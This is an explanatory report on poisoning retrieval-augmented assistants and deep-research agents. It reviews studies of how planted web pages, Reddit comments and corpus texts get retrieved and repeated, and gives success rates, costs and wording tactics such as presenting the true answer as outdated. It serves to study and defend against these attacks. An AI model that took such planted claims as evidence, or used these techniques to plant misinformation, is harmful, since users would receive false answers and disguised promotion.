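# How cheaply attackers can plant web content that retrieval-augmented assistants repeat

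## How an assistant comes to repeat a web page, and what planting one costs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews answer many questions by searching the web first. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents for the question and a language model writes an answer from them and from what it learned in training. An assistant that gets its documents from a live web search is called search-grounded. It can cover last week's news and link to sources, but it can also repeat planted content, which is text that someone put on the web so that an assistant would repeat it. Researchers call planting such text poisoning.

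People plant web content to sell things, push a political story, or test whether assistants will repeat it. How cheaply they can get it repeated depends on the price of an attempt and the share of attempts that end up in an answer, both of which are harder to estimate than they seem.

### From question to cited answer

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a receptor on immune cells. ChatGPT turns this into a query such as "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and after the first results it may send a narrower one, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". If someone had published a page about a CCR8 drug that doesn't exist, a lot would still have to go right for that page to reach the researcher.

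An assistant can repeat a newly published page only if it searches the web, and often it doesn't. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of the sources behind AI answers on mental health, sent 380 requests to each of three models with web search available. GPT-5.4 mini ran a search for 50.3% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash returned search data for 88.2%, and Perplexity's Sonar always searches. When GPT-5.4 mini didn't search, its answers still averaged more than 1,300 characters. The audit used the programming interfaces (APIs) meant for developers; the consumer products left out sources less often.

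Next, the assistant rewrites the question. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put 651 questions about American home internet through OpenAI's API 13 times and logged what the search tool did. The small model GPT-5.4 nano split each question into about four queries, which kept 43% of the user's words. It added the current year to 23% of the queries and a brand the user hadn't named to 28%. Across two same-day runs of a question, the queries overlapped by only 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%. Google describes a similar step, "query fan-out", in which a question about a weedy lawn produces searches like "best herbicides for lawns". The planted CCR8 page therefore competes for queries that its writer can't know in advance, and it may appear in one run but not the next.

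A search system can return only the pages or passages stored in its index. Google shows a page in AI Overviews only if it is indexed and qualifies for a snippet, the short extract under a search result. OpenAI tells site owners to let its crawler access their sites but makes no promises about placement.

The pages are then ranked against each other, and most planted text is probably eliminated at this step. In Chen and Koudas's logs, ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages that its own search ranked first, 12.2% of those at ranks 6 to 10, and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. All 22,315 links it cited came from that search, so a page must be retrieved before it can be cited. A page's chances of being cited look worse on harder questions. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT a set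 of difficult research questions, and it cited 229 pages and left out 9,358 others that it had retrieved.

Ranking well on Google doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will retrieve a page either. Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries, although for about half of those missing pages, another page from the same website did appear.

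A page that makes the list rarely reaches the model whole. The cutting is easiest to observe in open-source deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes three. Co-STORM joins the text of all the pages it has found and cuts it at 1,000 words per turn of its internal conversation. STORM cuts at 4,000 words. OmniThink splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three that best match each section of the report. Reddit and some other sites block simple page downloads, so the agent often has only the snippet, which is about 25 words. A false sentence at the bottom of a long thread can therefore be lost even though the search returned the thread.

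The remaining sources go to the model that writes the answer, and their order affects what at least some models cite. When Chen and Koudas shuffled eight sources, the model behind ChatGPT cited the same source in 60% of answers if it came first and 43% if it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect. The kind of source matters too. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared AI summaries with the pages they cited and found that the share of text drawn from social media and forums was up to 22 percentage points lower than their share of the sources would predict.

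Finally there is the link. Guerra and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four:

- *cited*: the answer contains the page's content and a link to it
- *used*: the content appears without a link
- *listed*: the link appears, but nothing from the page does
- *absent*: neither appears

An audit that collects only links will miss pages the assistant used without linking to them. It will also miss pages the assistant read and dropped, which is why *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands become visible in AI search, warns against treating displayed citations as a full record of retrieval.

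### The live index and the training data

The live index discussed so far can change within hours. In one test in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese assistant Doubao cited a post on an invented research topic within an hour of delivery.

Text can also reach an answer through training. Developers draw a model's training data from a training snapshot, a dated copy of web content. A page published after the snapshot can't influence answers this way until someone trains a new model on a newer copy. Deleting a page that was already copied doesn't remove whatever influence it had on the model. An attacker who targets training data therefore has to publish before the snapshot is taken and then wait, perhaps for many months, with little evidence of whether the attack worked.

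What a model learned in training influences which live pages it retrieves. Chen and Koudas asked the model behind ChatGPT, with search off, which brands it would recommend for each question. ChatGPT included brands on that list in its search queries in 67% of cases, compared with 11% for other brands. Search may also affect an answer's tone. Huang and colleagues put 11,000 real search queries to GPT-4o-mini with and without search, and tentative words such as "perhaps" were 40% rarer with search. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the finding is about answers in general, but it suggests that assistants may state claims taken from the web less cautiously.

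In this report, planted content is a false or self-serving claim written to pass for ordinary evidence. It differs from indirect prompt injection, in which a page carries hidden commands to the model and the attack works if the model obeys them. A planted claim works when the model does its normal job and reports a source's claims. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two attacks for this reason. The difference matters for defence because a model that ignores every command on a web page can still repeat a fake review.

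### Exposure, citation and mention

Three rates describe how far planted text gets. The exposure rate is the share of runs in which the search returns the planted text to the assistant. The citation rate is the share of answers that link to the planted page. The mention rate is the share of answers whose text contains the planted claim or name. Most attackers mainly want the mention, since few readers follow links.

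If the planted name never appears without exposure, then

$$P(\text{mention}) = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{mention} \mid \text{exposure}).$$

In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, software altered search results on their way to the agent. With one page altered, Co-STORM received the planted text in 60.6% of runs. Its report named the invented product or business in 50.6% of those runs, or 30.7% of all runs.

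The citation rate in the same experiment was 60.6%, because Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received it. The attack's success rate is therefore 61% if one counts citations and 31% if one counts mentions. Because the agent can't repeat text it never receives, the mention rate can't exceed 60.6%, however persuasive the wording, unless the attacker gets the text in front of the agent more often. The exposure figure also assumes that the edit survives the site's moderators and that the search engine has indexed it. Zhang and colleagues measured neither, so estimating success on the live web means multiplying these rates by both chances.

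The identity leaves out a second term, the chance of no exposure times the chance of a mention anyway. That term is zero for an invented name, and Zhang and colleagues saw no mentions without exposure, but it can be large for a name the model already knows. Chen and Koudas looked at ChatGPT's mentions of brands that the user hadn't named and found that in 46% of them, no cited page named the brand. Someone who planted a page praising a famous company and then counted the company's name in answers would mostly be measuring the effect of the model's training. Experimenters avoid this problem by using markers, which are invented phrases, names or numbers whose reappearance they can trace to the planted page.

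The choice of denominator causes at least as much trouble. Liu and colleagues published 27 articles on three subjects and queried ten assistants for a week. The citation rate across all 1,004 answers was 17.5%. For one of the subjects, an invented concept, they also report a rate of 62.9% "after first citation". That rate counts each assistant's answers only from the day it first cited one of the articles, so it excludes earlier days and every assistant that never cited them.

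The three subjects together produced 176 cited answers, which is 17.5% of all 1,004 answers but 46.9% of the 375 answers that came after a first citation. The later-stage rate rises to 62.9% when only the subject that worked best is counted. Liu and colleagues state that the overall and later-stage rates aren't directly comparable. The later-stage rate is a fair measure of how persistently an assistant cites a source once it has begun to, but someone deciding whether to pay for an attempt needs the rate over all answers, including failures.

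### What an attempt costs

Planting web content takes little money. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 for 13 posts on five Chinese publishing sites. Guerra and colleagues spent $1,080 on a study with 56 invented pages, which is under $20 a page even with the measurement included. How hard it is to plant a page therefore depends mostly on other requirements.

Planting a page takes human work. A language model can write the page, but people still have to invent a usable claim and check the result. Guerra and colleagues drafted 90 ideas and kept 56. Zhang and colleagues planted text of about 13 words, and their effort went into finding out which page the agents kept retrieving. Planting also gets harder as the number of items grows, partly because sites limit posting. CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, let Liu and colleagues' new accounts post twice a day.

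The time it takes for a page to be crawled and indexed varies a great deal. Google tells site owners that crawling takes from a few days to a few weeks, and that repeated requests won't speed it up. Within 48 hours, Google had indexed the pages that Guerra and colleagues submitted, but ten days passed before they had evidence that AI companies' crawlers had found pages on their established site.

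Account standing may be the hardest thing for an attacker to buy quickly. The news platform Toutiao required an account to have more than 1,000 followers before it could publish, and Reddit communities may require karma, the points that other users award. An old, established web domain offers similar standing and costs more than a new one. The $14 vendor posted from accounts with long histories on unrelated commercial topics. Its price was low because somebody had already built up that standing and was renting it out.

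Attacks can be compared by their expected cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its success rate. If an attempt costs $14 and works one time in four, the expected cost per success is $56. A single purchase that worked, like the one above, shows the cost of an attempt but not the success rate. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful because Guerra and colleagues found that nearly 37% of the variation left after accounting for their measured factors came from differences between subjects. Ten more attempts on a subject where attacks rarely work may therefore be less likely to produce a success than one attempt on another subject.

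The cost of a success also depends on what counts as one. The attacker pays for a page once, but users may ask about its subject a thousand times. If a $20 page gets into one in ten of those answers, each planted answer costs 20 cents, but if nobody asks, the $20 is wasted.

### Why an empty subject is easier to capture

In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) introduced the term "data void" for search terms for which the available material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Their example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with roughly 500 people. Search engines reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page was mostly text that weather, property and directory services generate for every town in the country. Anyone could have added a new page to those first results with a little search optimisation. Data voids arise in several ways, and Guerra and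 colleagues work with five kinds.

A void helps the attacker in three ways. A planted page can rank high without links or reputation because it has few rivals. No other retrieved passage contradicts it when the model writes its answer. The model has also learned little about the subject in training that it could use instead. Chen and Koudas found that, among small software vendors that ChatGPT's model had little information about, a cited third-party page naming a vendor was associated with 39.7 times the odds that the answer would name it. Among large internet providers, the figure was 4.2.

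Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern, with one exception. After first citation, their markers appeared in 32.2% of answers about an invented concept and in 3.5% of answers on a matter of opinion that people had already discussed widely. But the markers appeared in only 4.7% of answers about an invented product, even though it had also been absent from the web. This is probably because the product questions asked for comparisons and buying advice, and many pages already cover real products. An unused name therefore isn't enough if existing pages can answer the question. Liu and colleagues caution that topic, competition and type of question all changed together, so their design can't isolate the cause.

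A void is usually empty because hardly anyone searches for the term, so an attacker who fills one may reach almost no one. When Golebiewski and boyd checked a month of Bing searches for Harrold-Oklaunion, they found only a handful, probably their own. Somebody has to send people to the term, through a forum, a radio show or a news event. Guerra and colleagues assume this has already happened before their measurements begin, and none of the figures above include the cost of persuading people to search.

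## Experiments on document collections that the attacker can write to

In most laboratory studies of planted text, the experimenter adds the text directly to a copy of the document collection. Unlike a web page, the text doesn't have to survive moderation or be found by a crawler, so the studies measure only whether the search retrieves it and whether the model repeats it. Attacks under these conditions often succeed more than 90% of the time, even when the collection holds millions of other texts. This is a concern for a company whose assistant answers from shared internal files, but it is much weaker evidence about a new page on the open web.

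### PoisonedRAG: five texts among millions

This line of research began with Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*. Their attacker picks a target question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a target answer, which is the wrong answer the attacker wants, such as "Tim Cook". The attacker can't read the collection or query the model, but can add a few texts for each question. With $M$ target questions $Q_i$ and target answers $R_i$, the attacker looks for the set of planted texts $\Gamma$ that solves

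$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i;\ \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)) = R_i\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean collection, and $\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$ is the few texts the system retrieves for question $i$ after the attacker adds the texts $\Gamma$. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the model gives the target answer and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the share of target questions on which the attack works.

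Solving this directly would take access to the model and the collection. Zou and colleagues replace it with two conditions on each planted text:

- *Retrieval condition*: the text is among the $k$ texts that the system passes to the model. The retriever, the component that does the searching, turns the question and every text into lists of numbers and picks the $k$ texts whose numbers are most similar to the question's.
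- *Generation condition*: the model gives the target answer when the planted text is the only thing it has to read.

Each planted text has two parts, one that supports the false answer and one that gets the text retrieved. A language model writes the first part, which is about 30 words long. The attacker tests it on a model and asks for a rewrite if it fails. This process took about two GPT-4 queries per text. If the attacker knows nothing about the retriever (the "black-box" case), the second part repeats the question. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters (the "white-box" case) can compute a wording that scores even higher.

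On one collection, planted texts with only the question-matching part filled all the retrieved places but produced the target answer for just 3% of questions. Texts with only the supporting part filled 48% of the places and produced the target answer for 69% of questions. With both parts, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of questions. On another collection, the supporting part alone was enough to get the texts retrieved and produce the target answer.

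The main test, by Zou and colleagues, used Natural Questions (2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia), HotpotQA (5,233,329 texts from Wikipedia) and MS-MARCO (8,841,823 texts from web pages found through Bing). They chose 100 factual questions for each collection, planted five texts per question, and gave the model the top five search results. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the black-box attack, in which the attacker doesn't know the retriever, succeeded on 97% of questions for Natural Questions, 99% for HotpotQA and 91% for MS-MARCO. Across eight models of the time, success rates ranged from 88% to 99%. White-box attackers, who knew the retriever, did no better with PaLM 2, at 97%, 94% and 90%, so keeping the retriever secret protects a system very little.

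These rates slightly overstate the attack's success. An attack counted as successful if the target answer appeared anywhere in the response. One response that counted credited John Williams with *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. When people judged the answers, the success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. Without an attack, the system answered only 70% of those questions correctly, so some attacks targeted questions it already got wrong.

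The attack is also narrow. The black-box texts changed none of the answers to 1,000 questions that weren't targets. An attacker who wants to falsify 100 answers this way needs 500 texts and has to guess the questions fairly well.

### Why the poisoned fraction matters so little

If an attacker plants five texts about OpenAI's chief executive in the Natural Questions collection, those texts make up about 0.0002% of its 2.7 million texts. The retriever scores every text, but the model reads only the top five, and the planted texts resemble the user's question more closely than any others in the collection. If they take all five places, everything the model reads about the question is false. In the experiment, planted texts took 96% of the places on average.

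Adding 18 million texts on other subjects to a collection doesn't change which five passages the model reads, because none of them outranks a planted text. Zou and colleagues ran a similar test on a Wikipedia collection of 21,015,324 passages, and the black-box attack still succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions. A single genuine text can have more effect if it matches the question better than the planted texts do, because it takes a place in the top five and pushes a planted text down to sixth, where the model never sees it.

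The number that matters is how many of the retrieved texts are planted. Zou and colleagues varied it directly and measured how often the black-box attack succeeded:

| Planted texts among the five retrieved | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first planted text accounts for about half of the attack's effect, even though it appears alongside four clean texts. One likely reason is that the clean texts often don't answer the question. In a later study, GPT-4o-mini judged the top five results for 50 Natural Questions queries in an unattacked system, and for most queries it rated fewer than three of the five relevant.

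A larger collection can still make an attack less likely to succeed if it contains more good texts about the targeted question. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) planted one text for each of 3,452 questions and found that success declined overall as the collection grew, because more texts competed for the same places in the retrieval results. *MIRAGE* (2025) tested one planted text against one to five correct documents on biomedical questions, and the planted text succeeded less often with each correct document added. These results fit the data-void argument that planted texts do better on subjects with little accurate material.

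The percentages that papers report for poisoned collections are easy to misread. *CamoDocs* (2026) reports a poisoning ratio of about 0.019%, or 1,000 planted documents among 5.2 million. However, that is ten documents for each of 100 questions, which is plenty when the assistant retrieves only a few documents per question.

### CorruptRAG: one text per question

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that PoisonedRAG uses five texts per question, which are hard to plant for an attacker who can edit only one paragraph of one page. They add that five near-identical claims are easier to notice than one. Their attack, CorruptRAG, is limited to one text per question.

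The planted text takes only one of the top five places, so it has to outweigh other texts that may contain the right answer. CorruptRAG does this by presenting the right answer as out of date. The attacker therefore has to know the right answer, which is rarely difficult. One version of the attack uses a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose so that the false claim can also affect answers to related questions.

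Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared CorruptRAG with PoisonedRAG limited to one planted text, using four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. On Natural Questions, the two versions of CorruptRAG succeeded on 85% to 97% of questions, compared with 52% to 69% for black-box PoisonedRAG. On HotpotQA, CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% and PoisonedRAG on 60% to 83%. On MS-MARCO, the ranges were 85% to 96% for CorruptRAG and 55% to 69% for PoisonedRAG. The system retrieved the planted text 98% or 99% of the time on Natural Questions in both attacks, so nearly all of the difference there comes from how the claim is worded.

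Zhang, Chen and colleagues write that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer. The same figures weaken that criticism, because in their own test one planted text was enough for more than half of the questions. Five texts make PoisonedRAG reliable.

### Results on newer models

Most of the models in those tests are now old. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, reran both attacks on newer ones, again with one planted text and the top five results. They added an attack of their own that names the correct answer and explains it away as a mistake. These are the success rates on Natural Questions:

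| Model | PoisonedRAG (one text) | CorruptRAG (rewritten version) | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33% | 44% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 76% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 60% | 60% |

Newer models aren't consistently safer. When an attacker's text posed as an update, GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer far more often than GPT-4o did, and on HotpotQA the attack succeeded 91% of the time against GPT-5.5. This is perhaps unsurprising, since retrieval is meant to make a model prefer fresh documents to what it learned in training, and a model that accepts real corrections will tend to accept fake ones too.

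The table is hard to read as a trend for two reasons. First, the scoring again counts any response that contains the false answer as a success, even if the response mentions that answer to reject it. Such responses seem more likely when the planted text discusses both answers.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported an 85% success rate for the rewritten version of CorruptRAG against GPT-4o on Natural Questions, but Zhurekbay and colleagues got 44% when they reran it. The rerun kept only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, which makes the task harder but can't explain the whole gap. Suppose the original system got 30 of every 100 questions wrong without an attack, as PoisonedRAG's did, and CorruptRAG succeeded on all 30. To reach 85%, it would still have needed to succeed on 55 of the other 70, or 79%, which is well above 44%. The rest of the gap must come from details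 such as the prompts, the sample of questions or the wording of the planted texts, so a difference of 10 points between two papers in this field probably means very little.

### Salesforce's search agents

The systems described so far search once, using the user's own question. A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. PoisonedRAG succeeded less often against an early agent of this kind, with success rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three collections.

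Salesforce's blog post *Poisoning the Well* cites no fuller paper of its own, so its methods are available only in outline. Salesforce tested two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 641 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions take several searches to answer. As false answers, it used mistakes that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models had made on the same questions, which ensured that they were plausible.

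In the first experiment, the software put a planted document directly into the agent's search results. About 80% of responses gave the planted answer, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. The results were similar whether the document arrived in the first search or the fifth.

In the second experiment, Salesforce added the planted documents to a collection of more than 100,000 clean ones, and the agent had to search for them itself. With one planted document per question, the larger model gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. Salesforce also tried three documents per question, each supporting only one fact from it, as an attacker might write without knowing the exact question. This attack succeeded 18.5% of the time.

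The rate most likely fell from 80% to 23% because the agent always received the planted document in the first experiment but had to find it through its own queries in the second. If the document was equally persuasive once found, the agent found it in about 29% of runs (22.9 divided by 80).

The 100,000 clean documents don't explain this result well by themselves, because PoisonedRAG reached 97% in a collection about 27 times larger, where the texts planted for each question made up a smaller share of the total. PoisonedRAG had an advantage because the system searched for the exact question the attacker had written for. Salesforce's agent, like ChatGPT, broke a long question into queries that the attacker couldn't see.

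The search software probably matters as well. Salesforce used BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026), which supplied the test setting, found that GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1% when a newer retriever replaced BM25. A better retriever might find more genuine evidence or more planted documents, and Salesforce's figures don't show which.

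The planted answer appeared in 22.9% of responses, but accuracy fell by only 12.9 points, so roughly 10 points of the 22.9 probably came from questions that the agent would have missed without an attack. Replacing one wrong answer with another still matters to an attacker who is promoting something, but it harms the user less than replacing a correct one.

When planted documents reached them, the agents searched less and reported more confidence. Salesforce describes a switch from looking for information to verifying what the document claimed, after which the agent often reported the planted answer even though it had found no support for it. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark of agents given misleading evidence, has a simple model of why stopping early is so damaging. Suppose an agent that has read a false claim must get through $m$ more stages of research to reach the evidence against it, and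 at each stage it gives up with probability $s$. It then ends with the false answer with probability

$$1-(1-s)^m.$$

In this model, an agent with a 20% chance of stopping at each of five stages has a 67% chance of stopping at one of them. The agent answers every question correctly in a clean collection and always corrects itself once it sees the refutation, so an agent can score well on an ordinary benchmark and still be easy to mislead.

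In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave misleading documents to deep-research agents, including Google's Gemini Deep Research, and found that documents beyond the first had limited influence. The apparent authority of the source and the style of presentation mattered more. The limited influence of extra documents looks odd beside PoisonedRAG's table, but early stopping may explain it too, since a second document would have little effect if one convincing document is enough to end the search.

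Agents built on recent Chinese models resist crude forgeries better than careful ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, inserted forged documents into the results of agents running on Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5.1. On HotpotQA questions, simple fact-swapping succeeded at most 8% of the time. Documents that cited invented authorities succeeded 28% to 55% of the time in the more favourable of two test conditions.

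A third attack, which revised its strategy in response to the agent's behaviour, differed from the others by suppressing right answers more often than it planted false ones. In its first round, it reduced Qwen3-Max's accuracy from 92% to as low as 20%, although its success rate was only 20%, so in most of the runs it spoiled, the agent gave neither the right answer nor the planted one. An attacker could use this to make an assistant less reliable, but it would be less useful for promoting a product.

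### Who can write to the collection

All of these experiments assume that the attacker's text is already in the collection or in the retrieved results. The assumption is most realistic for shared company files. Zhurekbay and colleagues name enterprise wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties. An employee, a contractor or somebody with a stolen password can often edit such files. A planted page would also have little competition if, for example, the company has only one page on its expenses policy. The success rates measured in the laboratory are therefore a reasonable indication of the risk to these files. The attacker mainly has to get an account with editing rights and risk being identified by the edit history.

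The assumption that an attacker can add text to the collection is only partly true of open wikis, because anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles but other editors can undo the change. Zou and colleagues tested their attack by adding five passages per question to a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. On the live site, an attacker would have to fit those passages into real articles and keep them there until the assistant indexed them.

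They defend the assumption with an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. The estimate comes from research on training datasets, where an edit only has to be present when somebody copies the page. If an assistant reads the live page, the edit has to last until a user asks the question.

Anyone can publish a page on the open web, but a search engine may not index it or rank it in the top five. The laboratory systems always search, use the question as written, rank by similarity alone and pass the whole planted text to the model. A web assistant may skip the search, reword the question or cut the page down to a snippet. When Zou and colleagues paraphrased the questions in their laboratory tests, the attack's success rate on MS-MARCO fell from 91% to 79%.

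As a hypothetical example, if an assistant runs a search for half of the relevant questions, retrieves the planted page in a tenth of those searches, and repeats the page's claim 90% of the time it reads it, the claim appears in 4.5% of answers. The laboratory experiments provide evidence about how often an assistant repeats a claim it has read, but almost none about how often it searches or retrieves the planted page.

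These experiments may understate the danger in one respect, because most of their target questions have well-known answers. A model may be more likely to repeat a planted claim it reads when the topic is a data void, such as an invented product or an obscure person.

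## Experiments that alter search results before the assistant reads them

The experiments in the last section used collections that the researchers had assembled, so they couldn't show how often a real search engine would return planted text. Other researchers use a real search engine but alter its results. The agent searches as usual, software between the agent and the search service adds the planted text to the results, and the agent reads them as if they had come straight from the web. The researchers don't publish anything false, and other people's searches aren't affected.

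The software's changes to the search results determine what such an experiment can measure. Zhang and colleagues, at Cornell Tech, added text only to pages that the search had returned. If the search missed the page, the attack failed, so they could estimate how often the assistant would receive the text as well as how often the text would influence its answer. *SafeSearch* (2025) added a whole unreliable page to the results of the agent's first search. The agent always received that page, so the success rate measures only how the agent responded to it.

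In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 34 studies. They counted only 4 that put controlled content into real search results and 19 that used offline or simulated collections. They classed Zhang and colleagues' study as simulated, although its agents searched Google, so the count of 4 should probably be 5. None of the 34 studies tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial deep-research product.

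### How often agents retrieve the same editable page

If assistants already retrieve a Reddit thread often, an attacker can comment on it instead of getting a new page ranked. Zhang and colleagues first checked whether assistants do retrieve such threads often. They collected questions where people want advice and a false answer could do harm, such as how to cancel Comcast's Xfinity internet service or which cryptocurrency to buy. GPT-5.1 reworded each question ten ways. They then sampled 11 topic groups with 176 questions from this pool and put them to STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini and got Google results through a service called Serper.

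Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved were user-generated content, meaning pages that ordinary account holders can add text to. Reddit supplied more than half of these pages in every system.

To measure recurrence, let $R(q)$ be the set of pages that a system retrieves for question $q$. For a page $u$ and a topic group $C$, count the questions in the group for which the system retrieves the page:

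$$f_C(u)=\big|\{q\in C : u\in R(q)\}\big|.$$

Zhang and colleagues call a page recurring if $f_C(u)\ge 2$. Co-STORM had 54 recurring user-generated pages, STORM had 163 and OmniThink had 40. Each system had such a page in at least 10 of the 11 groups.

Two questions is a low threshold, because each group holds 11 to 33 questions and most are rewordings of one another. The most frequently retrieved pages are better evidence. STORM retrieved one page for 16 questions, and Zhang and colleagues report a maximum of 48% of a group's questions. Real users also word the same question in many ways, so a thread that is still retrieved after rewording is useful to an attacker.

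The overlap between systems is smaller. Zhang and colleagues measure it by dividing the number of recurring pages that two systems share by the number that either has:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 of 181 pages ($J=0.20$), and STORM and OmniThink shared 23 of 184 ($J=0.13$). One edit could therefore affect several systems, as the researchers conclude, but all three use the same search service and two share much of their code, so overlap with an unrelated assistant may well be lower.

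The number of recurring user-generated pages also varies widely by subject. STORM had 48 on cancelling Xfinity and one on weight-loss supplements, where official health sites probably fill the results.

### What a short addition did to the reports

For each group, GPT-4o-mini wrote a paragraph promoting an invented product or business, such as a cancellation service called CancelEase. In the snippet test, it cut the paragraph to about 13 words and the software added these to the end of the search snippet, which is often all that these systems get of a Reddit thread. In the full-page test, Zhang and colleagues fetched complete Reddit threads from an archive and added about 130 words to the end of each. These are the results, with mention given exposure in the last column:

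| System and test | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM, snippet, one page altered | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| Co-STORM, snippet, three pages | 66.1% | 66.1% | 40.9% | 61.9% |
| Co-STORM, full page, three pages | 35.7% | 35.7% | 18.8% | 52.5% |
| STORM, snippet, one page | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| STORM, snippet, three pages | 87.5% | 64.6% | 45.8% | 52.4% |
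| STORM, full page, three pages | 75.6% | 41.7% | 30.7% | 40.6% |
| OmniThink, snippet, one page | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| OmniThink, snippet, three pages | 78.7% | 52.5% | 32.8% | 41.7% |
| OmniThink, full page, three pages | 61.7% | 46.7% | 18.3% | 29.7% |

Accounts of this study differ on what its best-known figure, 38% to 51%, measures. Luo and colleagues write that reports cited the altered page that often. The study's introduction gives the same range as the mention rate among exposed runs, those in which the altered page reached the system. The results tables support the introduction, with mention rates of 37.8%, 48.6% and 50.6% (last column above). Citation rates in exposed runs were higher, at 60.0% for OmniThink, 72.5% for STORM and 100% for Co-STORM.

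Even the overall rates seem to exclude some questions. Zhang and colleagues calculate them over "assigned" runs, apparently those with a recurring page to alter. Co-STORM's exposure rate of 60.6% can't be a share of 176 questions, since 106 out of 176 is 60.2% and 107 is 60.8%. The figures fit 127 runs, with 77 exposures and 39 mentions. If the other 49 questions had no suitable page, the mention rate over all 176 was about 22%, not 31%.

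One comment per subject also probably wouldn't have produced these results. Zhang and colleagues describe the target in one place as the most frequently retrieved page in the group and in another as the most frequent recurring page "per query". For STORM's Xfinity questions, the published percentages work out to 23 exposed runs, but in the unaltered runs STORM never retrieved any one user-generated page for more than 16 questions, so some questions probably had a different target page. In that case, an attacker would have needed comments on at least two threads, which is still very little text.

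Zhang and colleagues conclude that a full page weakens the planted text's effect without eliminating it. They compare the full-page test, which altered three pages, with a snippet test that altered only one, and on that comparison the mention rate given exposure barely changes for Co-STORM. When both tests alter three pages, that rate falls by 9 to 12 points in every system. The overall mention rate falls further, and for Co-STORM it more than halves, from 40.9% to 18.8%. This is probably because Co-STORM has a limit of 1,000 words per turn, and the planted text came at the end of threads whose median length was already about that.

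Although the planted words made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the systems retrieved, 18% to 31% of the reports named the invented product. Reading a whole thread protects a system only slightly.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the length of the planted text, using only the Xfinity questions. About eight words were enough to get the page cited in most exposed runs, but the reports named the product in only 15% to 43% of them. With about 21 words, Co-STORM named it every time and STORM 89% of the time. These rates are noisy. With 13 words, Co-STORM named the product in 72% of exposed runs in this test but 41% in the main experiment, which used text of the same length on the same subject. Both figures come from fewer than 20 exposed runs.

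So little text may work because a snippet of 11 to 15 words that closely resembles the question can be particularly convincing to a language model, according to Harold Triedman, one of the researchers, in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. The experiment favoured the attacker because GPT-4o-mini optimised the text with access to at least 80% of the group's questions. An outsider would have to guess them, though a question like "how to cancel Xfinity" isn't hard to guess.

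### Why the three systems differ

All three systems used the same language model, so the differences between them come from the software around it. Co-STORM adds every snippet it retrieves to its notes without checking the content, which explains why it cited the altered page whenever it received that page. STORM simulates conversations with experts who have different perspectives, and some of these conversations do not use the planted text. But STORM also retrieves about 28 pages per question, compared with 12.5 for Co-STORM, so it received the altered page more often. The two effects roughly offset each other, and STORM had the highest mention rate in the one-page test.

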